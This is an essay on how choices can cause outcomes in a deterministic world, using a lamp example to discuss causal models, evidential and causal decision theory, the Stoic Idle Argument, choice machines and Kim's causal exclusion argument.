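# How Choices Cause Outcomes in a Determined World

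## Determinism, the block universe and the elements of a causal model

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, entails its state at every other time. If the thesis is true, it covers human choices too. *Timeless Control*, an essay on how anyone can control a future that physics determines, gives the example of a person deciding at 7:00 in the morning whether to switch on a lamp. In a deterministic world, the state of things at 6:00 and the laws entail both her decision and whether the lamp will be lit at 7:02, so it is unclear what her deciding contributes.

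Her question belongs partly to the metaphysics of causation, which studies what it is for one event to bring about another. It also belongs to decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, because one of the main rules of choice is that an agent should consider what her act would cause.

### Determinism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, Carl Hoefer writes that determinism requires the world to have a well-defined state at any given time and laws of nature that are true at all places and times. The world is deterministic if its state at a given time and the laws together logically entail its state at all other times, or at least at all later ones, as the premises of a proof entail its conclusion.

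The state must be that of the whole world, or of a very large part of it. A perfect description of the house at 6:00 would not determine whether the lamp is on at 7:02, because something could arrive from outside in the meantime. If nothing travels faster than light, the description must cover everything within 62 light-minutes, a sphere that reaches past Jupiter. Philosophers of science prefer this global formulation to one based on chains of causes. An ordinary cause, such as the person's wish to read, is enough to make her switch on the lamp only if nothing interferes, and the list of possible interferences is endless. Such a cause also looks more like her reason for acting than like a threat to her freedom, whereas the state of the world before she was born doesn't look like a reason of hers.

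Determinism does not mean that anyone could predict her choice. No intelligence inside a world like ours could have enough computing power to work out that world's future. Determinism also differs from fatalism, the claim that what will happen will happen whatever anyone does.

Whether the actual world is deterministic is an open question. Even Newtonian mechanics, the theory that inspired the idea, may not be deterministic. John Norton described a ball at rest on top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape. Newton's laws allow the ball to stay there forever or to start sliding at any moment in any direction, though some philosophers doubt that the dome counts as a proper Newtonian system. Whether quantum mechanics is deterministic depends on the interpretation. The puzzle about the lamp doesn't require strict determinism, however. If a single random event occurred once in a thousand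 years in an otherwise deterministic world, determinism would be false, but the person at the switch would face the same puzzle.

In a wide class of physical theories, including the classical ones, the entailment between states under deterministic laws runs in both directions if it runs at all. The complete state of the world at 7:02, together with the laws, entails the state at 6:00, just as the state at 6:00 entails the one at 7:02. Hoefer observes that people know this but tend to ignore it because they are used to thinking of both causation and explanation as running from past to present. Nobody concludes that the world at 7:02 caused the world at 6:00. Anyone who holds that the decision causes the light, and that the light does not cause the decision, therefore needs an asymmetry that the entailments do not provide.

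### The block universe

The block universe is the view that past, present and future events all exist in one four-dimensional whole, with no privileged present. Ismael writes in *The Open Universe* that before the twentieth century, people usually imagined the universe as a large spatial thing unfolding in time, with a fixed past and an open future. Relativity theory presents space and time as a single manifold of events, with no worldwide "now" that could advance as the universe unfolds. Events in the block still have an order, which *Freedom vs. Eternalism* (2023) describes as the B-series. It keeps the temporal direction of events but drops the ontological distinction between past, present and future.

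*Timeless Control* points out that words like "before" and "already" apply to positions within the block, and that the block as a whole has no date. It is therefore a mistake to picture the block as existing before 7:00 with the lit lamp already inside it. Cause and effect are also relations between events within the block.

Determinism and the block universe are independent. Suppose two complete histories obey the same laws and agree on every event up to 7:00, but the lamp is lit at 7:02 in one and dark in the other. Each history can be a four-dimensional whole in which 7:02 exists as fully as 6:00 does, even though the laws and the events up to 7:00 do not entail whether the lamp is lit at 7:02. *Libertarian freedom in an eternalist world?* (2022) makes the general point that eternalism, the thesis that all times exist, leaves open how one time-slice is related to the next. If eternalism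 implied determinism, any two possible worlds with the same first slice and the same laws would have to share their entire history, and eternalism does not require that. In *How We Could Have Libertarian Free Will*, Balaguer and Chan (2025) use such an eternalist picture to argue that undetermined free choices are compatible with a God who knows the whole future.

A determined world can equally well have a moving present. On the moving-spotlight theory, all events exist and each time is present in turn. On presentism, only the present exists. Either view can be combined with laws that allow only one continuation, and the result is close to how most people imagine determinism. Ismael, in *Rethinking Time and Determinism*, describes how strongly the picture of a deterministic universe unfolding influences discussions of free will. Determinism is defined in terms of states, times and laws, without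 reference to which time is present. Hoefer (2023), in *Notes to Causal Determinism*, remarks that "the present" does not occur in any physical theory's description of the world. Relativity is hard to reconcile with a present that is the same for all observers, but that difficulty does not depend on whether the laws are deterministic.

The person at the lamp can therefore have two different worries. One is that earlier events settle what she will do, as determinism implies, and the other is that the outcome exists at its own place in time whether or not anything earlier settles it, as the block universe implies.

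### A causal model of the lamp

A causal model is a set of variables with equations or probabilities that state how each variable depends on its direct causes. The method goes back to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the standard apparatus. For the lamp, let seven variables each take the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. Dark stands for its being dark outside, Mood for the person's being in a contrary mood, Decision for her deciding to switch the lamp on, Switch for the switch's being on, Current for there being power in the house, and Lamp for the lamp's being lit at 7:02. Street lamp stands for the light in the road, which has a sensor. Her blind is down and she cannot tell how dark it is outside, but the little light that seeps past the blind affects her without her noticing. The equations are:

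- Decision = Dark if Mood = 0, and 1 − Dark if Mood = 1
- Switch = Decision
- Lamp = Switch × Current
- Street lamp = Dark

These are structural equations, with the effect on the left and its direct causes on the right. A diagram of the model has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. One chain of arrows runs from Dark through Decision and Switch to Lamp, and a separate arrow runs from Dark to Street lamp. A variable's causes are upstream of it and its effects are downstream, so Dark is upstream of Decision and Lamp is downstream of it.

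Dark, Mood and Current are exogenous, meaning their values come from outside the model. Those values and the equations determine the values of all the other variables. If it is dark, her mood is normal and the power is on, she decides to switch on the lamp and both lamps are lit. In this respect the model is a small deterministic world, though it has only seven variables, while the state of the real world at 6:00 has a vast number. The modeller assumes that whatever the model omits, such as an intact bulb, is in place. The choice of variables also affects which ones count as direct causes. If the model had an extra variable for the current in the wire between switch and bulb, Switch would no longer be a direct cause of Lamp.

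There are two ways to suppose, within such a model, that she decides to switch on the lamp. One is conditioning, which means updating the probabilities given that decision while leaving every arrow in place. The probability of A conditional on B is the probability of A and B together, divided by the probability of B. Suppose that it is dark with probability 0.5, that she is in a contrary mood with probability 0.1, that the two are independent, and that the power is certainly on. The probability that she decides to switch on the lamp is then 0.5, made up of 0.45 from dark mornings in a normal mood and 0.05 from light mornings in a contrary one. Conditional on that decision, the probability that it is dark is 0.45 divided by 0.5, or 0.9. The probability that the street lamp is lit is therefore also 0.9, so her decision is good evidence that it is lit, even though she cannot affect it.

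An intervention sets a variable to a value and cuts the arrows that lead into it. To represent do(Decision = 1), one replaces the equation for Decision with Decision = 1 and leaves the other equations alone. Her lamp then lights, as it does under conditioning, but Dark and Street lamp keep their original probabilities of 0.5 because a change to Decision can affect only the variables downstream of it. Randomized drug trials aim at interventions in this sense. A coin flip decides who takes the drug, so education and health insurance no longer influence who does. An intervention need not involve human action, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* defines it simply as an appropriately exogenous causal process.

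Interventions also give the model a direction. Switch = Decision and Decision = Switch are the same equation in algebra, but they differ as structural equations. The structural equation Switch = Decision implies that changing the person's decision would change the switch, but that a child flipping the switch would not change the person's decision.

In an actual case, B depends counterfactually on A if B would have been different had A been different. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, defines this for causal models. Y depends on X if there is another value of X such that setting X to it by intervention would change Y from its actual value. Suppose the power is on and the person has switched on her lamp. Whether her lamp is lit depends on her decision, because it would stay dark under do(Decision = 0), but whether the street lamp is lit does not. Where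 the equations allow more than one value, Beckers requires only that Y might have been different. Counterfactual dependence is arguably sufficient for causation, but it is not necessary. If Suzy's rock shatters a bottle that Billy's rock would otherwise have shattered a moment later, her throw causes the shattering although the shattering does not depend on it. Using interventions to decide what would have been different is one theory of counterfactuals among several.

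### Two rules of choice

In decision theory, a person's options are the propositions she believes she can make true by deciding. An option's expected value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Those probabilities have to depend on the option. For example, studying makes passing more likely, which a student overlooks if she reasons that studying is pointless whether she is going to pass or fail. The two main decision theories disagree about what this dependence is.

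Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the option whose performance would be the best news, and uses conditional probabilities:

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) · V(O)

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the option with the best expected causal consequences. In its earliest form, due to Robert Stalnaker and to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, it uses the probabilities of counterfactuals:

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) · V(O)

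In both formulas, A is an act, the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and V(O) is the value the agent places on O. A □→ O means "if A were performed, O would result".

The rules differ when an act is evidence for an outcome that it does not influence. Suppose that the person has no use for her own lamp and that switching it on reduces value for her by 1 unit, but she is about to walk the dog and values a lit street at 10. Suppose too that deliberating gives her no further clue to how dark it is. The evidential formula gives switching on a value of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 and leaving the lamp off a value of 0.1 × 10 = 1, so it favours switching on. The causal formula uses the probability that the street would be lit if she switched on, which is the same as the probability that it is lit, 0.5. Switching on is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 and leaving the lamp off is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the causal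 formula favours leaving it off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives medical examples with the same structure, in which a condition and a behavioural symptom have a common cause. The most famous such case is Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put money in a box or left it empty according to the choice it expects.

Decision theory in its best-known form, as Lewis (1981), in *Causal decision theory*, noted at the outset, leaves causal relations unmentioned. David Lewis's own version of CDT puts them into dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a full statement of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her options. For the dog-walker there are two: the street is lit whatever she does, or it is unlit whatever she does. Lewis weights each hypothesis K by its unconditional probability:

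U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(A & K)

Switching on the lamp is worth 9 under the first hypothesis and −1 under the second, which averages to 4. Leaving it off is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second, which averages to 5. These averages match the results of the earlier causal formula.

Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, sets out conditions under which the two causal formulas must agree. Each available act must have a determinate outcome that would result from it, and each outcome must settle everything the agent cares about and be equivalent to an act combined with a state of the world. If the first condition fails, the formula with counterfactuals can give a badly wrong value. Gallow imagines someone who can pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land. Then "she would lose $99" and "she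 would lose $100" are both false and each has probability zero, so the formula gives the bet an expected value of zero, even though she is certain to lose at least $99 if she takes it. Lewis avoids this result because his hypotheses include the chance that each outcome would have.

Brian Skyrms used the same formula as Lewis but described the hypotheses as full specifications of the causally relevant factors outside the agent's influence at the time of decision. This description raises a difficulty in a determined world, because the state of the world at 6:00 and the laws of nature both seem to be outside the person's influence. A hypothesis that contained both in full would entail whether she switches on the lamp, so it would be inconsistent with the option she does not take.

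## Why deliberation makes a difference although the future is fixed

The person at the lamp could conclude that there is no point in deciding. The lamp will be lit at 7:02 or it will not, and if the answer is already fixed, thinking about it seems like a waste of effort. Ancient critics of the Stoics turned this reasoning into a formal argument, now known as the Idle Argument or the Lazy Argument. The Stoics believed that everything that happens is determined by fate, which they understood as a web of causes that includes every event. Their critics replied that people who believed this would have no reason to do anything.

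### The Idle Argument

The Roman statesman and philosopher Cicero reports the argument in *On Fate*, which the Logic Museum publishes in Latin and English. His example is a patient who wonders whether to call a doctor:

1. If it is fated that you will recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
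3. One or the other is fated.
4. Therefore, there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero adds that the argument works equally well without the word "fate", from the premise that "You will recover" has been either true from all eternity or false from all eternity. The version about fate matches the worry from determinism, and the version about eternal truth matches the worry from the block universe, so a good reply has to answer both.

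The trouble is that "whether or not" in premise 1 has a weak sense and a strong one. Suppose the patient is going to call a doctor and recover. In the weak sense, he will recover whether or not he calls, because it's false that he calls and doesn't recover, and also false that he stays at home and doesn't recover. Premise 1 is true in this sense, but it gives him no reason not to call. Calling is pointless only if he would have recovered even without calling, which means that his recovery doesn't depend counterfactually on the call. That is a much stronger claim, and it doesn't follow from his being fated to recover or from its always having been true that he will.

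Chrysippus, who headed the Stoic school in the third century BC, rejected the argument for a related reason. He divided facts about the future into simple and complex ones. If it is a simple fact that Socrates will die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it would be wrong to add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", because the intercourse is fated as well as the birth. Similarly, the wrestler Milo cannot wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. Chrysippus called such events co-fated, and he held that calling the doctor is as much fated as recovering.

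Wrestling requires an opponent, but patients sometimes recover without a doctor. Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, therefore takes Chrysippus to mean more generally that an effect is co-fated with all the causal factors necessary for it in the actual course of events. In Hildebrandt's account, the Idle Argument treats fate as a series of milestones in a person's life, but the Stoics meant the whole network of causes, including the person's own deliberations. Chrysippus's reply doesn't imply that every action matters. If an illness will clear up by Friday with or without treatment, calling a doctor is pointless because treatment makes no difference, not because the recovery is fated.

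Alexander of Aphrodisias, an Aristotelian who wrote around AD 200, applied a version of the argument to deliberation. He argued that if earlier causes determine what people do, they gain nothing by deliberating, because they must do what they would have done without it. This has the same flaw as the argument about the doctor. Determinism implies that the person at the lamp will do one particular thing after deliberating, but not that she would have done the same thing if she had not deliberated, because the earlier causes may work through her deliberation.

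Chrysippus used a cylinder on a slope to explain how causes work through a person. A push starts the cylinder moving, but it keeps rolling because of its shape, and the same push might not have moved a square block. Hildebrandt gives the human example of a chocolate cake on a buffet. Seeing the cake prompts a person to act, but whether she eats it depends on her tastes, her beliefs about her health and her self-discipline, so two people can see the same cake and act differently.

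Elsewhere Alexander argued more cautiously by comparing two mistakes. People who wrongly reject determinism lose nothing by it, he claimed, because in a determined world they do what they were always going to do. People who wrongly accept it may become lazy and neglect things they could have done, so he concluded that it is safer not to believe in determinism. Hildebrandt considers this more successful than Alexander's other arguments, because it requires only that the belief might make ordinary people lazy. Hildebrandt thinks it unlikely that many people would conclude that their actions don't matter, but some might doubt that they control their actions in a way that motivates effort. Alexander overlooks that beliefs have effects in a determined world too. If believing in determinism makes people lazy, it does harm whether or not determinism is true. That would be a reason to avoid the belief,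 but it is no evidence that deliberation is useless.

Carneades, another ancient opponent of the Stoics, thought the Idle Argument careless and argued against fate differently. If everything has antecedent causes, he said, all events are bound together in one web, necessity produces everything, and nothing is in our power. But something is in our power, so not everything happens by fate. His argument concerns whether a choice is up to the person who makes it, not whether anything depends on the choice. The patient's call could make the difference between life and death and still not be up to him in Carneades' sense.

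### The fatalist's causal model

In *Timeless Control*, Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the appeal of fatalism by a causal model that people may have in mind without noticing it. They imagine determinism as an author, which he calls the Determinator. At 6:00 the Determinator writes down that a person will decide to switch on the lamp at 7:00, and separately writes down that the lamp will be lit at 7:02. In this model, past and future are both effects of a single cause, and the choice does not cause the outcome. The fatalist concludes that the lamp would have been lit even if the person had decided otherwise, which follows correctly from the model, but the model is wrong.

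A numerical example shows how much difference the missing arrow from choice to outcome makes. Let R be 1 if the person wakes up with a reason to want light, such as a book to finish, and 0 if she does not, each with probability 0.5. Let C be 1 if she chooses to switch on the lamp, and suppose that C matches R with probability 0.9. Let L be 1 if the lamp is lit at 7:02. In the chain model, R influences C and C influences L, and L matches C with probability 0.99. In the fatalist's fork model, R influences C and L separately, and L matches R with probability 0.99 whatever she chooses.

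If an intervention sets C to 1, the lamp is lit with probability 0.99 in the chain model. In the fork model, the intervention does not change R, so the lamp is lit with probability 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, the same as if she had not chosen at all.

Conditioning on her choice gives a much smaller contrast. In the fork model, the probability that R = 1 given C = 1 is 0.9, so the lamp is lit with probability 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892. A fatalist can therefore accept that people who decide to switch on their lamps usually have light.

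| Probability that the lamp is lit | Chain model | Fork model |
|---|---|---|
| given C = 1 | 0.99 | 0.892 |
| under do(C = 1) | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| given C = 1 and R = 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| given C = 1 and R = 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The models' predictions differ only for mornings when her choice and her reason differ, as when she has nothing to read but chooses to switch on the lamp anyway. About 100 of every 1,000 mornings should be like this. If the chain model is correct, the lamp will match her choice on about 99 of them, and if the fork model is correct, on about one. An observer who first gave the two models equal probability, and then saw the lamp match her choice rather than her reason on just one such morning, should give the chain model a probability of 0.99.

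The evidence is this strong only because the example allows no third model. If some unrecorded factor influenced both her choice and the lamp, the lamp could follow her choice on those mornings even though the choice had no effect on it. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl for the point that the language of probability cannot express a causal relation. Frequencies support a causal conclusion only together with assumptions about what can affect what.

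Suppose next that her choice C matches her reason R every morning. Both models then predict the same frequencies for everything anyone could record. R, C and L all equal 1 on 49.5% of mornings and all equal 0 on another 49.5%, and L differs from the other two on the remaining 1%. Yet under do(C = 1), the lamp is lit with probability 0.99 in the chain model and 0.5 in the fork model. So in this case the statistics don't force people to draw the causal diagram in one particular way, although Yudkowsky writes as though they do.

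This is the situation in a determined world if R stands for the complete state of the world at 6:00. That state and the laws entail her choice, so no one could ever observe her choosing differently from what they entail. In practice, any reason an observer can record is only a small part of the complete state, and her choices will sometimes depart from that reason, as they did in the earlier lamp model when she was in a contrary mood. Observers in a determined world can therefore gather ordinary evidence that lamps follow switches and switches follow decisions. But this evidence cannot refute a fatalist who insists that the complete state at 6:00 produces the choice and the light separately.

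*Timeless Control* has two other objections to this fatalist. The first is that the fork model violates locality, the principle that causal influence passes through neighbouring regions of space and time. An influence from 6:00 to 7:02 has to pass through the world at 7:00. The fatalist could answer that the influence passes through some part of the world other than her decision. But then there should be a second route to the lamp, and anyone who inspects the wiring will find only the one through the switch and her hand.

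Yudkowsky also objects that nobody can compute the future from the past without computing something that looks exactly like the present. This is too strong as a general claim about determined systems, since a formula can give a planet's position a century from now without going through the positions in between. But nobody has such a formula for a person making up her mind. As far as anyone knows, working out from the state at 6:00 whether the lamp will be lit requires working through her deliberation to find what she will decide.

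### Changing a moment and determining it

Controlling the future doesn't require changing it, though someone who accepts the chain model might object that it does, and that nobody can change what is fixed. Change happens to things that persist through time, such as the lamp, which is off at 7:00 and on at 7:02. A single moment doesn't change in this way. If the lamp is on at exactly 7:02 on a particular morning, it is never also off at that moment.

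Yudkowsky points out that moments could change only in a second kind of time, a meta-time. At 3:00 meta-time, the lamp would be off at 7:02, and at 3:01 meta-time it would be on at 7:02. But the moment 3:00 meta-time would never change either. If control required the power to change single moments, the person would have to change a moment of meta-time, for which she would need a meta-meta-time, and so on without end. This regress doesn't depend on determinism, so if the inability to change a moment ruled out control, it would do so in an undetermined world as well.

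She can determine what happens at a moment. Her decision is one of the causes of the lamp being lit at 7:02, and this doesn't require the lamp to be dark at 7:02 first. Cicero makes a similar point about truth in *On Fate*. "He will come", when true, is as unalterable as "he has come". But Cicero writes that people who say a true statement about the future cannot become false are explaining the meaning of words, and have not shown that fate makes anything necessary.

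Her action does change what would happen to the lamp without further interference. *Timeless Control* gives the example of a rock rolling down a hill, which would reach the bottom if nothing outside acted on it. If someone stops the rock and walks away, it would then stay where it is. Similarly, the lamp at 6:59 would have stayed dark if nobody had touched the switch, while at 7:01 it would stay lit. Only parts of the world can change course in this way, because nothing outside the whole world could interfere with it. Adding a free will that acts on physics from outside would not change this, since physics and the free will would together form a larger whole with a single history.

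Yudkowsky also compares the future with the past. Suppose that someone rescued three toddlers from a burning orphanage at 6:30, and it is now 7:30. The rescue and its outcome are fixed, but it would be absurd to conclude that the rescuer made no difference or deserves no credit. He argues that being fixed shouldn't deprive future choices of their effects either. The comparison is a good answer to the worry about the block universe, where past and future have the same status. It is less effective against the worry about determinism, because an opponent can say that the rescue became fixed only when the rescuer acted, whereas in a determined world the state of the world long before her birth already entailed it. Answering this objection requires the causal model, in which the earlier state leads to the toddlers' survival through the rescuer's decision.

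### Choice machines

It is easier to see what deliberation contributes in a world that everyone agrees is deterministic. Gary Drescher, author of *Good and Real*, described one in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. A computer program specifies the starting conditions of a virtual world and how to calculate everything that happens next. Things change from moment to moment, but the program determined every event at the outset.

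An agent has fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. Its program computes what would happen if it moved right and what would happen if it moved left. It then compares the results according to its preferences, which give fruit a positive value and a fall a negative one, and moves right. Drescher calls such a system a choice machine, and he thinks that people do more or less the same. On his account, choice is a particular kind of computation. He argues that denying that a choice occurs because the result was predetermined is no better than denying that a computer is really adding a list of numbers because their sum was predetermined.

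The agent never moves left, but its program has to predict what would happen if it did. The program predicts a fall, and that prediction is a cause of the agent not moving left. The counterfactual "if it moved left, it would fall" is therefore useful in a determined world, even though its first part never comes true.

Drescher compares the choice machine with an agent that acts at random and with a fatalist agent, which sees no point in doing anything because nothing can differ from what is already determined. Suppose each agent faces 100 such situations, with the fruit on the left in half of them and on the right in the other half. An agent gains 1 point for each piece of fruit and loses 10 for each fall. The choice machine collects all the fruit and scores 100. The random agent picks a side by a rule unrelated to where the fruit is, so it can expect 50 pieces of fruit and 50 falls, for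 a score of −450. The fatalist agent stays where it is and scores 0. The programmer could have worked out all these scores beforehand, and no agent could alter its own, but the scores differ because the agents run different programs.

Drescher concludes that acting is not futile just because the future cannot be altered. The fatalist agent is right that nothing in its world will depart from what the program determines. But it wrongly infers that it might as well do nothing, and it gets no fruit partly because it makes that inference. Anyone designing agents to achieve goals would build choice machines, and Drescher expects natural selection in a large enough virtual world to produce them too.

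The choice machine shows what people gain by deliberating, which was Alexander's question. Its success depends on comparing outcomes. If that comparison were replaced with an instruction always to move right, the machine would go over the cliff in half of the situations.

The example assumes, however, that there is a right answer to what would be true if the agent moved left. Drescher calls this the "would be-if" relation and admits that he has no full theory of it. He mentions the proposals of David Lewis and Judea Pearl but doubts that they are necessarily right for making choices. The example of the fruit and the cliff doesn't require a full theory, because every plausible account gives the same answers. But Drescher also claims that an agent can have a choice about things it cannot cause, even in the distant past, and the accounts give different answers in those cases.

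### The exclusion objection

A critic can accept that the light depends on what happens in the person's brain at 7:00 and still deny that her deliberation causes anything. On this view, neural activity does all the causing, and her deciding merely accompanies it. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the best-known argument for this conclusion. He argued against non-reductive physicalism, which holds that mental properties have effects of their own and are not identical to physical properties but supervene on them, meaning that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference.

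List and Menzies set out the argument as follows in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*. Suppose a mental property, such as a person's decision, causes her hand to move. Because the physical world is causally closed, there must also be a physical property that is causally sufficient for the movement, plausibly the neural property on which the decision supervenes. According to the exclusion principle, if a property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it can cause that effect. The decision therefore cannot cause the movement, which contradicts the initial assumption.

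Kim defended the exclusion principle mainly because the alternative seemed absurd. *Kim on Causal Exclusion 2*, a set of extracts from his work, includes his argument that if a mental event and a physical event were each an independent sufficient cause of some behaviour, the behaviour would be overdetermined, like the death of someone hit at once by two bullets, either of which would have killed. It is hard to believe that every deliberate movement has two such causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls this the leading objection to non-reductive physicalism. Identifying the decision with the neural property would avoid the problem by leaving only one cause. But many different neural patterns can amount to the same decision, so it is hard to say which of them the decision is identical to.

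Another reply, which Gebharter (2024) notes in a survey, is to say more precisely what a cause is. List and Menzies do this with an example from the philosopher James Woodward. Richard Andersen and his colleagues at Caltech recorded neural activity in monkeys' parietal reach region, a part of the brain that encodes intentions to reach for things. Their program used these recordings to predict, with 67.5% accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, where guessing would achieve 12.5%. The program used average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing produce the same average. The same intention can therefore occur with many different patterns in the individual neurons. When a monkey reaches for fruit, is the cause its intention or the exact pattern of firing in its neurons on that occasion?

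List and Menzies answer that a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect. For F to make a difference to G, two counterfactuals must be true:

F is present □→ G is present

F is absent □→ G is absent

On the difference-making account of causation, a cause must pass two tests in the possible situations most similar to the actual one. The effect must occur when the cause is present, and it must not occur when the cause is absent. A monkey's intention to reach for a fruit passes both tests, because the monkey reaches for the fruit with the intention and does not without it. The exact neural pattern that realizes the intention fails the second test, because without it a slightly different pattern would probably have realized the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached for the fruit.

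Two simpler cases show why both tests matter. Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. It pecks at a target that happens to be crimson. The crimson colour is sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target, so the difference-maker is the target's being red. In List and Menzies' own example, a drug cures patients at doses of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. "A dose above 50 mg" fails the first test, since 100 mg would not have cured him. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the second, since he would also have recovered on 200 mg. The difference-maker was a dose of at least 150 mg.

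List and Menzies prove that when the tests replace causal sufficiency, the exclusion principle holds in some systems and fails in others. If any small change in how the brain realizes the intention would make the effect disappear, the intention and the exact neural pattern can both be causes. If the effect would survive some of these changes, the intention can be a cause but the exact pattern cannot, which is the reverse of the exclusion Kim described. Kim's verdict is correct in other cases. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at crimson, being crimson would be the cause and being red would not.

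The person at the lamp is like the monkey. The lamp would still have come on if her neurons had realized the same decision slightly differently, but not if she had made a different decision. By this standard, her decision made the difference, rather than the exact firing pattern.

Kim answered that he meant a different kind of causation, generation or production, which he held to be in many ways stronger than counterfactual dependence. List and Menzies object that he never explained what production is. One proposal is that an event produces another if the second would follow the first under a wide range of background conditions. But a man who takes contraceptive pills reliably fails to become pregnant, and the pills don't cause this. The example shows that reliable sufficiency isn't causation, but it doesn't show that production must amount to reliable sufficiency. Someone who regards production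 as basic can still claim that only the neurons produce the movement.

Whether a person's decision itself produces the outcome matters less when she is deciding what to do. Someone at a light switch wants to know what would happen if she decided one way or the other. The room would be lit if she decided to turn the lamp on and dark if she decided to leave it off, even if it turned out that only her neurons produce the movement of her hand.

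### What difference-making leaves open

The reply is weaker when it relies on interventions. To test whether a variable has an effect of its own, an experimenter normally changes it while holding the other possible causes fixed. This is impossible for a decision and the neural pattern that realizes it, because the decision cannot change unless something in the brain does. Ohmura and his co-authors conclude that the interventionist account is unsuitable for testing whether a mental level acts on the physical level beneath it. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) replies that arguments for exclusion rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. We should not expect a decision to have an effect while its physical basis stays the same, any more than we would expect a target to stop being red while remaining crimson.

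The difficulty resembles the one about exact determinism. If the neural pattern always fixes the decision, no recorded case will show the same pattern with a different decision, and an observer who knows the pattern will not predict the movement any better by learning the decision. *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) discusses Gebharter's argument that the theory of causal Bayesian networks, the probabilistic form of causal models, supports the exclusion argument, which says that the pattern leaves the decision no causal role. This is a problem for interventionists, because their account is founded on that theory. They can reply that the hand still moves in the same way if one varies the pattern while holding the decision fixed. It is impossible to vary the decision while holding the pattern fixed, and the critics and Woodward disagree about whether that is a reason to deny that the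 decision is a cause.

The verdict on the monkey also depends on which situations count as most similar to the actual one. List and Menzies assume that if the exact neural pattern had been absent, another pattern would have realized the same intention. This assumption is natural, but if the most similar situations were ones in which the monkey had no intention to reach, the exact pattern would also pass both tests. Woodward (2014), in *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, defends an interventionist reply that differs somewhat from theirs, partly because he makes different assumptions about counterfactuals. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two objections to their account, develops an alternative from Yablo's earlier work, and questions whether the exclusion principle fails for difference-making. The lamp example also raises a further problem. In a determined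 world, a situation in which the person decides otherwise must differ from the actual world in its past or its laws, and the two tests do not specify which.

Difference-making alone does not distinguish deliberation from simpler causes. A thermostat makes a difference to the temperature of a room without comparing alternatives, and the reply to Kim applies equally to it and to a choice machine. A choice machine is special because its behaviour depends on a computation of what would happen under each of several actions.

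Whether her conscious decision is the mental state that makes the difference is a separate question. List (2022), in *Mechanical Choices*, describes a challenge associated with the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet's experiments on voluntary movement. On this view, unconscious brain activity causes both the movement and the experience of choosing it, which would be a fork model inside her head. Kim's argument, if it worked, would rule out conscious causes in every case, whereas Libet's challenge depends on evidence about whether the movement would still have occurred without the conscious choice. List treats the challenge from determinism as distinct from both, because her decision could cause the light to come on even if no other decision was open to her.

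## What it means for options to be open to a determined agent

The person at the lamp thinks she has two options, switching it on and leaving it off. If her world is determined, the state of the world at 6:00 and the laws of nature entail which of these she will do, and the other will never happen. Whether the light comes on can still depend on her decision, but it is unclear why something that was never going to happen should count as an option.

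### Three senses of "open"

"She could leave the lamp off" can mean that the past and the laws of nature allow her to leave it off. In this physical sense, a determined world leaves only one of her options open. Ismael points out that the answer changes if one counts only the part of the past that could have affected her by 6:59. Something 30 light-seconds away at that time might still reach her before 7:00, so even under deterministic laws, many futures are compatible with everything that could have influenced her by 6:59. This doesn't help her much as an agent, because which of those futures occurs depends on what arrives from elsewhere, not on her deliberation, and the complete state of the world at 6:59 still allows only one future.

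The same sentence can mean that nothing she knows rules out her leaving the lamp off. She doesn't know the position of every particle in the room, and she couldn't calculate her own future from them even if she did. In this epistemic sense, both options are open to her.

A third meaning comes from how the agent deliberates. In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky (2008) tries to explain "could" without relying on synonyms such as "can" and "possible". On his account, an agent could bring about whatever her search over actions can reach. The search starts from the situation as she represents it, applies each action she knows how to perform, and works out where that action would lead. A deterministic process can carry out all these steps, as the choice machine does.

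The physicist Carlo Rovelli (2024), in *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy*, gives the example of a chess program on a laptop. The program cannot store every possible game, so it computes what would follow from various moves and picks one using learned weights. At the start of a game White has 20 legal moves, and the program evaluates alternatives among them although it will play only one. Only one result is possible given the initial state, but the program reaches that result by computing, and without the computation there would be no move. Rovelli concludes that the future really is open from the perspective of a deliberating agent, because deliberation consists of analysing different futures.

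In some cases, an option is open in one of the three senses but not in another. Suppose the person will switch on the lamp and the power will stay on.

| | Allowed by the complete past and the laws | Not ruled out by what she knows | Reached by her search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on the lamp | yes | yes | yes |
| Leaving the lamp off | no | yes | yes |
| Jumping out of the window | no | no | yes |
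| A power cut at 7:01 | no | yes | no |

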